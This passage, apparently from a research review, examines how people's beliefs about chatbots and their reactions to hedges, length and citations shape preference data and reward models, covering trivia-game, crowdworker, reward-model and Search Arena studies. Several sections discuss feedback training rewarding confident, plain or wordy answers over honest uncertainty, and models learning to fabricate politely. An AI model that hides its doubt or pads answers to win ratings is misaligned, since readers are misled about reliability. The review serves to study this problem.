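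Each of the eight expectations was related to at least one outcome, such as success, usability or trust. Eight expectations, three systems and five outcomes gave about 120 possible comparisons, of which around six would be statistically significant by chance. Vanderlyn and colleagues report 27 significant results, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The effects were generally largest where the system didn't behave as the person had expected. People who expected a long exchange were less successful with the version that returned stored text than people who didn't expect one, and they found it less usable. But the researchers didn't assign the expectations, so people who held them may have differed in other ways, such as patience or skill at writing questions.

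The participants' written comments contain most of what the hypothesis predicts, but they don't establish the connection it depends on. One participant said they would use the chatbot like a search engine. Others expected information that was "100% correct", "a clear, precise answer", or sources they could verify for themselves. Each of these comments came from a different person, and the study doesn't report whether the people who thought of a search engine were also the ones who wanted certainty and sources.

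People can evidently revise some expectations when a system plainly fails to meet them. After three conversations with the stored-text version, users' agreement that it would clarify a vague question fell by 2.35 points on a five-point scale.

Other researchers have assigned descriptions at random, which gives better evidence about cause. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues had people plan a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and others that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". Hired workers actually wrote the replies, without knowing which description each participant had read.

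The descriptions that suggested competence raised people's expectations but lowered their ratings of the bot. On a five-point scale, participants who had read them expected a usability of 3.10, compared with 2.41 for those who had read descriptions suggesting less competence. After using the bot, the first group rated its usability lower (3.58 against 4.02) and were less willing to keep using it (3.42 against 4.25). Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. The rival assimilation theory, which predicts that high expectations raise ratings, fit the competence results poorly.

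If contrast theory also applies to the lookup belief, people who expect an exact record may rate a hedge low because it disappoints them, without rating a plain answer any higher than they otherwise would. They would still choose the plain answer over the hedge, so preference data couldn't show whether the hedge disappointed them or the plain answer impressed them. However, the travel bot's users weren't choosing between two answers, and "trained professional" describes a bot's ability, not where it gets its information.

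(Khadpe and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the bot worked, mainly to find out who suspected a human. One thought it must be using "a database full of responses". The workers did have a database of hotels and flights, so this was wrong about the replies but roughly right about the facts in them.)

Zewe's *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports a 2023 experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told 310 people different things about a mental health chatbot's motives. One group heard that it cared about users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Of those told the chatbot cared, 88% believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those warned about deception believed the warning. Those told the chatbot cared rated its mental health advice more highly, although all three groups used the same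 systems.

Expectations raised ratings here but lowered them in the travel experiment. One possible reason is that motives are harder to check than competence, so people were less likely to be disappointed during a conversation. Another is that the groups read different text. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and it replied more positively in turn. The effects were also larger with GPT-3, a language model, than with ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect better conversations, not just a different view of the same words. Testing the second link requires giving every group the same text.

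### Explaining next-word prediction

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing beliefs about where answers come from. They randomly assigned people to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as machines and explained next-word prediction, including the random choice among likely words, using the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." Another presented them as tools for getting tasks done, and the third presented them as companions.

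In a first study of 470 people, those who saw the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, didn't trust language models noticeably less. The only clear difference in trust was between people who saw the tool video (4.77 on a seven-point scale) and those who saw the companion video (4.31), with the other groups in between. People who saw the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48).

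A second study, with 604 people, used factual questions. Participants answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether all people are born with fingerprints. For each question they saw a reply of about 100 words from a made-up language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether its reply was correct and whether it contradicted itself. They then recorded how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

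| Video | Same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. The machine video mattered more when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, agreement fell 23 percentage points, from 85% for consistent replies to 62% for self-contradictory ones. Among people who had watched the machine video, it fell 30 points, from 87% to 57%. This suggests that knowing how a model works can make people more alert to one kind of flaw without making them more sceptical overall.

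This is modest evidence that the lookup belief doesn't have a large effect on how readily people accept an answer. Judging by the public surveys, many of the people who saw no video probably thought that Theta looked things up, and the machine video should have made that belief less common among those who watched it. But overall agreement barely changed. Chen and colleagues didn't ask about the lookup belief, though, and viewers were never told that a model working from its weights alone doesn't consult a database. Some may have added next-word prediction to their existing picture instead of replacing it. The participants also never chose between a plain answer and a hedged one, and none of Theta's replies had sources.

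Showing people the randomness directly may not work any better. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 people at a university each read a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, sets of ten answers to the same question. They expected seeing the variation to help people understand that the model samples from many plausible replies. They found no statistically significant change in trust, though with 19 people they could have detected only a large change.

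The interviews help explain why. Some participants compared the ten answers with one another and took agreement as a sign of reliability. The display showed the variation accurately, but one participant also said that differing answers showed the model was "really knowledgeable", because it had brought up more facts, whether or not all of them were true. Someone who pictures the model as a large database could easily reach the same conclusion.

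There is also indirect evidence about search. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how language models answer people's information requests, cites two studies in which users trusted responses more when web search was present. In its own tests of three models, search didn't consistently make responses more reliable, fair or safe, so the extra trust may not always be deserved. It isn't clear from this whether users were responding to the idea that a search had taken place or to something else that search adds, such as links or more recent facts.

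### Other reasons for the same preferences

People could prefer plain answers without having any view of where they came from. The simplest reason is effort, since a hedge gives them more to read and leaves them to decide what to do next. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged a language model's output with or without web search results beside it. With the search results, participants were better at spotting false statements but rated the system lower, perhaps because they had found its mistakes. The researchers suggest that the effort of processing so much extra text may also have contributed, especially as participants had no personal reason to want an accurate answer. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, so it supports reading effort only as a possibility.

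Fluency is another possible explanation. When people can't check the facts, they may judge how smoothly an answer reads and whether it is coherent. Chen and colleagues' participants rated how well Theta justified its answers on a seven-point scale. They gave consistent replies 5.42 and self-contradictory ones 4.20, but correctness made no significant difference. A hedged answer such as "It dates from 1096, but I'm not sure" doesn't contradict itself, but it could seem less coherent than the bare date, even to a reader who doesn't imagine a database.

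Some users also assume that machines are objective. In *Beyond Tools* (2025), an interview study of heavy users of language models, most participants described the models as rational, consistent and decisive. One let a model make whole decisions for her, including which courses to take and where to live, when she struggled to decide or doubted her own preferences. An answer of "I'm not sure" would be little use to her even if she understood next-word prediction perfectly. Two other participants thought of language models as average decision-makers, so not all heavy users share the assumption. It is also a mental model, but it concerns what kind of judgement a machine has, and correcting the lookup belief might not change it.

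These causes can all operate in the same person, and a single choice of the plain answer is consistent with all of them, but each implies a different prediction. If effort is the cause, a hedge should make an answer less appealing by about as much as any other phrase that takes as long to read and is no more useful. If fluency is the cause, people should dislike the same hedge just as much when they think a human wrote it. If people assume that machines are objective, they should accept a hedge more readily from a human expert than from a chatbot. If the lookup belief is the cause, people's preference should change when they learn something different about where the answer came from, even though the wording stays the same.

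### The missing experiment

No known study links the lookup belief to preference labels, the recorded choices that make up preference data. Surveys measure the belief but don't collect choices between answers. The experiments on descriptions and videos vary other beliefs and measure ratings, trust or agreement. For now, the second link is supported only by a plausible mechanism and by evidence that some beliefs about a system affect how people judge it.

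Researchers could easily test whether a belief about the system changes how people judge its answers. They could have a model generate answers and save them in a database, then truthfully tell one group of participants that the system finds its answers in a database, and another that a language model generated the answers word by word without searching the web. A third group would hear nothing about where the answers came from. Everyone would compare the same pairs of answers, so any average difference between the groups beyond chance would have to come from what the researchers told them.

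Each pair of answers would need to differ in only one respect. Some pairs would compare a plain statement with a hedged one, with neutral words added to the plain statement to match their lengths, so that reading effort couldn't explain the preference. Others would vary citations, length, or agreement with an opinion the participant had already given. The questions should include some with settled answers and some with uncertain ones, because a participant who believes the model looks up answers might accept a hedge about a disputed matter but reject one about a date.

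Researchers would also ask participants how they thought the system worked, before the explanation and again at the end, because people may not believe the explanation. In the experiment on the mental health chatbot, more than half of the people who were told it was manipulative didn't believe it. For some pairs, researchers should also ask how likely each answer is to be correct. This would measure the most important number in the worked example, which is how likely someone who believes the system looks up answers thinks a hedged answer is to be correct. It would be best to ask separate participants, because a question about accuracy could change which answer people choose.

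The real effect could be far smaller than the gap between 88% and 40% in the worked example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 50% at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 1,560 independent choices in each group, and more if each person made several. That is affordable for an online study. A difference of that size would be worth knowing about, since moving from 50% to 55% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2.

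The researchers could then fit a separate reward model to each group's choices and use both models to score answers that neither group had seen. If the two models scored hedged answers similarly, the belief probably had little effect on the preference data for training to amplify.

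## How people judge answers that express uncertainty

Researchers know more about how people react to hedges than about why. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study, examined what chatbots wrote, what readers did with it, and which texts people had picked in the preference data behind a public reward model. The chatbots were 2023 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2, so the findings about them are now out of date, but the findings about readers should hold for longer.

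When Zhou and colleagues gave these chatbots multiple-choice questions with no further instructions, only 5% of the answers contained any wording about certainty. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or a statement of certainty, 20% of answers were emphatic ("I'm confident it's...") and 14% contained a hedge. Only 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, so the chatbots sounded far too sure. Their hedges were still informative, because hedged answers were correct less often, at 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

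### Relying on an answer

Zhou and colleagues designed a trivia game to test how people respond to wording that expresses certainty or doubt. Players saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Palau?", and the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, but not the answer itself. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Each of the 25 players judged 106 openings. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. They also relied on him nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, such as "The answer is...", so they treated answers without any wording about certainty as certain.

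These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The questions were hard and the answers were hidden, so players could judge only by the wording, and looking something up took no effort. The game also measures what people believe about an answer, not whether they like it, and someone who looks up a hedged answer may be grateful for the warning.

In a second version of the game, players saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had decided well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. There were three groups of 25 players:

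- With a calibrated Marvin, which was emphatic when right and hedged when wrong, players made the right decision 97% of the time.
- With an overconfident Marvin, which gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was calibrated after that, players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and 86% of the later ones.
- With an underconfident Marvin, which hedged five correct answers in the first 20 rounds and was calibrated after that, the figures were 66% and 98%.

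Players therefore learned to adjust for Marvin's needless doubt but not for its false confidence, at least within 30 rounds. Players with the overconfident Marvin also took its hedges less seriously. They relied on 9% of hedged answers, against 3% in a comparison group, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The groups were small. Zhou and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who weren't trying, so ordinary users might learn more slowly.

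Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, ran a similar game with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each language pair had 45 participants, who each judged 30 openings per language. Most of the openings came from language models. Participants relied on emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. These rates are lower than Zhou and colleagues' 90%, but the ranking was similar. People relied on plain openings even more than on emphatic ones.

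The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged opening when it was in Japanese than when it was in English, probably because Japanese speakers hedge so routinely that a hedge is weak evidence of doubt. Hedges also made up 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or uncertainty in Japanese. Adding hedges to a chatbot's answers may therefore do little to warn readers who have learned to overlook them.

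Rathi and colleagues also multiplied how often people relied on emphatic openings by how often GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong. This gave 7.5% for English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% for Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). These figures estimate how often an emphatic answer would mislead someone, but they don't account for how often a reader would see one in each language. They also assume that people rely on a model as readily for exam questions as for questions about obscure capitals.

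### Penalising doubt and rewarding emphasis

Preference data provides more direct evidence of what people like. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets, two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one synthetic, that the open-source project OpenAssistant used to train a reward model. They compared how often hedges and emphatic wording appeared in the preferred and rejected texts. They also had the reward model score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities.

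| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with this wording won | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | – | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% | −1.86 |

(The 47% and 48% follow from the shares, because each comparison has one chosen text and one rejected text. For hedges, 4.47 / (4.47 + 5.02) = 0.47.)

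In the datasets Zhou and colleagues studied, people penalised doubt but didn't reward emphasis. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, and they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts. The researchers had expected people to favour it, since the chatbots used so much of it.

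Feedback training would push models towards "I'm 100% certain" if people rewarded emphasis, but towards plain statements if they only penalise doubt. The trivia players trusted plain statements just as much as emphatic ones. Because plain statements sound less boastful, a developer who checked only for boastful wording would not notice that the model was expressing less doubt.

The penalty for hedges in the datasets is small. A text with a hedge won 47% of the time instead of 50%, which a reward difference of about 0.12 would explain. The reward model's scores for plain and hedged openings differ by 5.89, and under the Bradley-Terry formula people would then choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The two measurements aren't comparable, so they don't show that the reward model magnified a slight dislike nearly fiftyfold. In the datasets, a hedge was usually one phrase in a longer text with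 other merits and faults, while in the test of the reward model it was almost the whole text.

The counts also don't show that people disliked the hedges themselves. The chatbots' hedged answers were wrong more often. If the same was true of the hedged texts in the datasets, people may have rejected some of them for being wrong. People may also have valued hedges where they were appropriate and disliked them elsewhere, in which case the average would hide both reactions.

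In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They hid these instructions from the paid crowdworkers who judged the answers. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each answer, another marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

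Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought that cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without instructions about tone, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. These results are strong evidence that tone affects what people believe about an answer, and they suggest one way that a dislike of hedges could enter preference data even if raters are trying to reward accuracy.

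Hosking and colleagues also found that assertive answers got slightly higher quality ratings than answers with no instruction about tone, while cautious answers got the lowest. The advantage for assertive answers conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' counts. One likely reason is that "assertive" covers much more than phrases such as "I'm certain". An answer can be assertive because it gets straight to the point and gives full instructions, and people might like that without liking declarations of certainty.

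The low ratings for cautious answers have a similar problem, because the instruction to sound unfamiliar with the topic also made some answers less helpful. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model responded that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Raters would probably mark that down whatever they thought of hedges. The researchers excluded refusals from their analysis of missed errors, but an answer like this one can be unhelpful without being a refusal.

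### Recent reward models

The closest thing to a recent replication tests reward models rather than people. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used and one that led a public ranking at the time. Using questions with known answers, they compared the same answer introduced by "The answer is..." and by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

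They argue that a good reward model would rank the four possible replies in this order:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

A hedge should slightly lower a correct answer's score, because it understates the model's knowledge, and raise a wrong answer's score, because it warns the reader. For wrong answers, all five reward models did the opposite, scoring plain ones above hedged ones significantly more often than not. They also penalized hedged correct answers heavily. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

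This is much better evidence than the older scores, because it uses complete answers and holds their content fixed. It shows that reward models still penalised hedges even when developers had trained them more carefully. But it reveals little about the people whose choices were used to train those models. A reward model could have learned to penalise hedges because people disliked hedging, or because hedged answers in its training data were often worse.

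Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in chosen and rejected texts, but there is no such count for the preference data behind the leading chatbots of 2026. Raters may have become more tolerant of hedges as developers wrote better guidelines, or less tolerant as models became more accurate and fewer hedges were needed.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Psychologists studied a similar question about human advisers well before chatbots, and their results don't fit a general dislike of uncertainty. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated how confident an adviser sounds from whether the advice allows for more than one outcome. A hedge usually combines the two. "I am not sure, but the Cubs will win" is certain advice from an unsure adviser. When an adviser says "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win",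 the advice is uncertain, but the adviser sounds quite sure of the number.

Participants used advice to predict the results of sports matches, then rated the advice. They gave lower ratings to advisers who said they weren't sure, but didn't mark advice down for including a range of outcomes or a probability. An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results in more detail. Participants rated advice with an exact or approximate percentage above advice that only named a winner. When they had to choose, more than 80% picked an adviser who gave an approximate chance over one who named a winner.

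However, people rated "will probably win" below "will win", so they seem to have liked precise uncertainty better than vague uncertainty. The one study that tested emphasis found that people rated advisers who said "I am very confident that" above advisers who said nothing about their confidence. People did not reward emphasis in Zhou and colleagues' datasets. They may find it more natural for a person to vouch for a forecast than for a chatbot to vouch for a fact, but nobody has tested that explanation.

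Later experiments measured whether people followed the advice. Across 12 studies in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) asked 17,615 participants to make forecasts, mostly about sport, and offered them a forecast to use instead of their own. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus. Some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the studies, participants were at least somewhat more likely to follow the advice when it included the range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Ten of the studies used advice from a statistical model, so the result isn't limited to human advisers.

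In the older experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. This conflicts less with Gaertig and Simmons than it seems to, because both advisers gave likelihoods. The students were choosing between bold and moderate estimates, not between certain and uncertain advice. People may be happy to hear a probability but prefer a high one, and in the 2018 studies the preference for uncertain advice was greater when the stated probability was larger.

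Reactions to expressed uncertainty also depend on who is judging. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when the situation was very certain. Choosing reflective raters might therefore lead to better ratings for hedged answers on open questions, but not on questions with a settled answer.

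Most of this research concerns uncertainty about the future, so it has limited relevance to chatbots. Everyone knows that nobody can look up tomorrow's score, but the capital of Mauritania is already a fact, so uncertainty about it can only mean that the speaker doesn't know. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, a review of psychological research, suggests that people may find this kind of uncertainty the most unpleasant, because the facts exist and the problem is their own ignorance. The review is about people's own uncertainty, but they may judge a chatbot's uncertainty in the same way, especially if they believe it looks things up and take "I'm not sure" to mean that its search failed.

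Fein and colleagues tested the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which is a kind that Gaertig and Simmons found people dislike. A reward model might score "there is about a 70% chance that the answer is..." quite differently. For some questions, a chatbot could avoid the problem by attributing the uncertainty to the subject instead of to itself. "I'm not sure there is a single founding date" and "Oxford has no clear founding date" tell the reader much the same thing, but only the first makes the chatbot sound unsure. If the findings about forecasts carry over, people should prefer the second. This wouldn't help when a model can't reliably recall a fact that historians have established, because "I'm not sure" is then the accurate thing to write.

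### When uncertainty helps the reader

Whether people like a hedge is a separate question from whether it helps them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured usefulness by comparing three language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The models' confidence came from the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Readers couldn't see these probabilities. They saw an answer with an explanation and estimated how likely it was to be correct.

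The researchers then paired correct answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the correct answer had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The correct answer ranked higher in 75% to 78% of pairs using the models' own confidence, but in only 59% or 60% using the readers' estimates. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but their usual explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by being too confident.

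In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing ratings, since no reader used a system whose hedges were always accurate. Zhou and colleagues' calibrated Marvin was such a system, and people who played with it did very well.

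Judging the model's answers more accurately didn't help people answer the questions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and their accuracy stayed close to the model's even with matching hedges. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. Outside an experiment, they could have looked it up, and prompting people to do that is the main practical use of a hedge. A rater who has no time to look anything up benefits much less from a hedge and might reasonably prefer an answer without one.

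Some ways of showing uncertainty can make people rely on a model more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, people agreed with the model more when the display gave an uncertainty for each token. When it showed uncertainty about relations within the answer, people clicked links or searched the web less often and reported relying on the AI more, though they didn't agree with it more often. Some may have taken the display as a substitute for checking. A single uncertainty for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final decisions, which could be useful or harmful depending on whether those decisions were right.

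Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. About 29% of the replies either questioned the answer ("Are you sure?") or disputed it. Both reactions were more common after hedged answers, questioning slightly more so. Hedges may therefore lead people to ask for more, which would be a good result. But chatbots may also hedge more on topics that people would question anyway, and the records don't show whether users searched elsewhere or liked the answers.

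### Testing the argument of *The Polite Liar*

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the best-developed philosophical case that people's dislike of doubt has corrupted feedback training. It argues that raters reward confident, polished answers and penalise admissions of uncertainty, so models learn to make things up politely. The argument borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. DeVilling claims that training rewards the impression an answer makes regardless of its truth, but not that models intend anything.

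DeVilling acknowledges that the essay contains no new data. To support its central claim that raters prefer confident answers to hedged ones, it cites a 2020 paper on training models to summarise text. Summarising is a poor test of this claim because the facts are in the source document, so a summary seldom needs a hedge. The studies described above are more relevant, but they support some parts of the argument better than others.

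These findings support the claim that raters penalise doubt, although the effect was small in human choices and large only in the reward models. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating more than any other type of error. This further supports the claim and is close to DeVilling's point that raters mark down "I don't know".

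The claim that raters reward confidence is weaker. In Zhou and colleagues' data, people chose plain texts over emphatic ones, so answers benefited from not expressing doubt. DeVilling could reply that a plain statement is a confident one, and the trivia players did treat it that way. But if so, telling raters to mark down overconfident language wouldn't be enough, because a misleading answer may contain none. Raters would need to know which plain statements the model had little basis for.

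Factual errors lowered the overall ratings in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, though by less than refusals did. DeVilling therefore overstates the case in writing that truth "carries no gradient" in this kind of training, meaning that a model gains nothing by being right. Raters cared about truth but were bad at detecting errors, particularly in assertive answers. Poor detection might improve if raters had more time, better tools or more knowledge of the subject, whereas indifference to truth would require a new training goal.

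Politeness probably doesn't explain any bias against hedged answers either. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people often hedge to be polite, particularly towards someone of higher status. A speaker who has no doubt may still say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" because it is more courteous than "You misunderstood this paragraph". Raters who rewarded politeness would therefore reward some hedges, especially in answers that correct the user. A simple count of hedges would include these polite ones along with those that express real doubt.

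DeVilling's distinction between calibration and what the essay calls humility is better supported. A model's probabilities can be perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is..." every time, readers can't tell which answers are doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues measured almost exactly this gap between a model's probabilities and what readers can infer from its answers. Their result doesn't depend on any explanation of the gap, which would be just as much of a problem if raters had never penalised hedging.

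## Do people reward short answers and citations?

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers might want them to be short and cite a source. People's votes on chatbots that search the web support the prediction about sources but go against the one about length. The largest public collection of such votes comes from Search Arena, a section of the chatbot-testing site Chatbot Arena. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from March to May 2025.

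### How votes become coefficients

Search Arena shows users two search-augmented models' answers to their question side by side, with the models' names hidden, and lets them vote for the better answer. The 13 models came from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and 58% of their prompts were in English.

Only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups, such as asking when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Most of the others asked for things like analysis, recommendations, explanations or a summary of several sources. Many of these have no single right answer, so Miroyan and colleagues treat a vote as a record of what one person preferred. To check that people weren't voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random votes.

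To find out which features of an answer go with winning, the researchers added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + w × d)))

Here sA and sB are the two models' overall scores, and d is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as length. The researchers rescale d so that a feature measured in words is comparable with one measured in links. They then find the scores and the coefficient w that best fit the votes. If w is positive, the answer with more of the feature wins more often than the models' scores alone would predict.

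Because every model has its own score, the coefficient for length is positive only if models do better on the questions where they write more than usual compared with their rivals. A strong model that always writes at length doesn't make it positive.

These are the main results. The last column shows the chance that an answer with one more unit of the feature would beat an answer from an equally strong model.

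| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual for normalised features, then it is roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers. In that case, the effects are modest for any one vote but large enough to matter over thousands of votes.

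### Longer answers win

People generally preferred longer chatbot answers rather than shorter ones, with a coefficient of 0.334 for length. The preference was less than half as strong for factual lookups, but people still leaned towards the longer reply. A belief that chatbots store answers should matter most for these questions, because a database could plausibly hold the answer.

The votes fit a weaker version of the prediction, that people care less about length when they only want a fact. But the votes provide little evidence about very short answers, because replies to factual lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis and 423 for creative writing. Most voters with a factual question were probably choosing between a paragraph and a longer paragraph, so a reply consisting only of a date might have done better or worse than the coefficient suggests.

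The site also didn't ask voters how they thought the models worked. People who believe that models look up their answers might want shorter answers than everyone else does, and the average vote could still favour long ones.

Miroyan and colleagues describe the result as a bias towards verbose answers, but we can't tell from the votes whether people liked the length itself or what the extra words contained. A longer answer can cover more of a vague question, include a fact that the other answer left out, or just look as if more work went into it. Search Arena's visitors had come to try out chatbots, so they may have been more willing to read long answers than someone who wants to know when a shop closes.

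Length can distort other findings about style. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious answers got the lowest ratings and tended to be shorter, so some of the apparent dislike of caution may have been a preference for longer answers.

### Correcting for length

If voters prefer longer answers, a developer could raise a model's rank in a vote-based ranking by making it wordier. To correct for this, analysts usually use the same formula to estimate the length coefficient along with the models' scores, then rank the models by their scores alone. This estimates which model would win if both answers were equally long.

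Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons, and its answers are always one unit longer. A 60% win rate corresponds to a difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405, in the formula. Length accounts for 0.334 of that, leaving 0.071. With answers of equal length, the formula predicts A would win only 52% of the time, so most of its lead came from length.

Arena, the organisation behind the site, made this kind of correction using about 7,000 of the early votes. After it adjusted for length, a third model joined the two that shared first place. After it adjusted for the number of citations, the models ranked closer together, with several tied. When it adjusted for length, citations and types of source together, only length and the number of citations remained statistically significant. People's preference for citations is therefore not just a side effect of long answers having more of them.

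The correction treats all extra length as padding. If an answer is longer because it mentions a drug interaction that the other answer missed, the correction removes some of the credit for that too. It also changes only the ranking. Miroyan and colleagues have released the votes, but a reward model trained on them would still learn to favour long answers unless its developers made a similar adjustment.

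### Voting for citations

The preference for citations was strongest when users asked for analysis and was not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with fixing software. This may be because users can check a suggested fix by trying it.

People tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites, community blogs and social media, but were less likely to prefer those that cited Wikipedia (a coefficient of −0.071). We would not expect the Wikipedia result if people wanted a chatbot to behave like a reference work. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or not current enough for questions about the news. These effects are small, though, and Arena's earlier analysis found no significant effect of source type after controlling for length and the number of citations.

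Users didn't always prefer the models that cited the most sources. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cited fewer sources than similar models without that step, but users generally preferred their answers. Miroyan and colleagues found that these models discarded irrelevant pages as they reasoned.

The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with search and one without, in the part of the site for ordinary chatbots, with the links turned off. Over 544 comparisons the two versions did about equally well overall, but people preferred the searching version for factual lookups, even though they couldn't see any citations. Some of the apparent appeal of citations may therefore come from the better-informed text around them.

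The most worrying result is that irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split answers into separate claims, compare each claim with the page it cited, and label the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradictory. They conclude that users may be responding to the mere presence of citations.

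That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on length. Because of the cost, the researchers labelled only about 800 conversations. If the labelling model sometimes confused supporting pages with irrelevant ones, the errors would have made the two coefficients more similar. The "irrelevant" label covered both pages that were only loosely related to the claim and claims that differed subtly from what the page said. A voter who checked a claim of the second kind might have been satisfied.

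Contradictory citations had no significant effect. This doesn't show that people overlook contradictions, because the estimate would be imprecise if the sample contained few such citations.

All the Search Arena results are correlations. They also can't show that people prefer citations because they mistakenly believe language models look up their answers. Every visitor was using a system that could search, so even a person who understood it perfectly might have wanted to see what it found.

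### Adding citations at random

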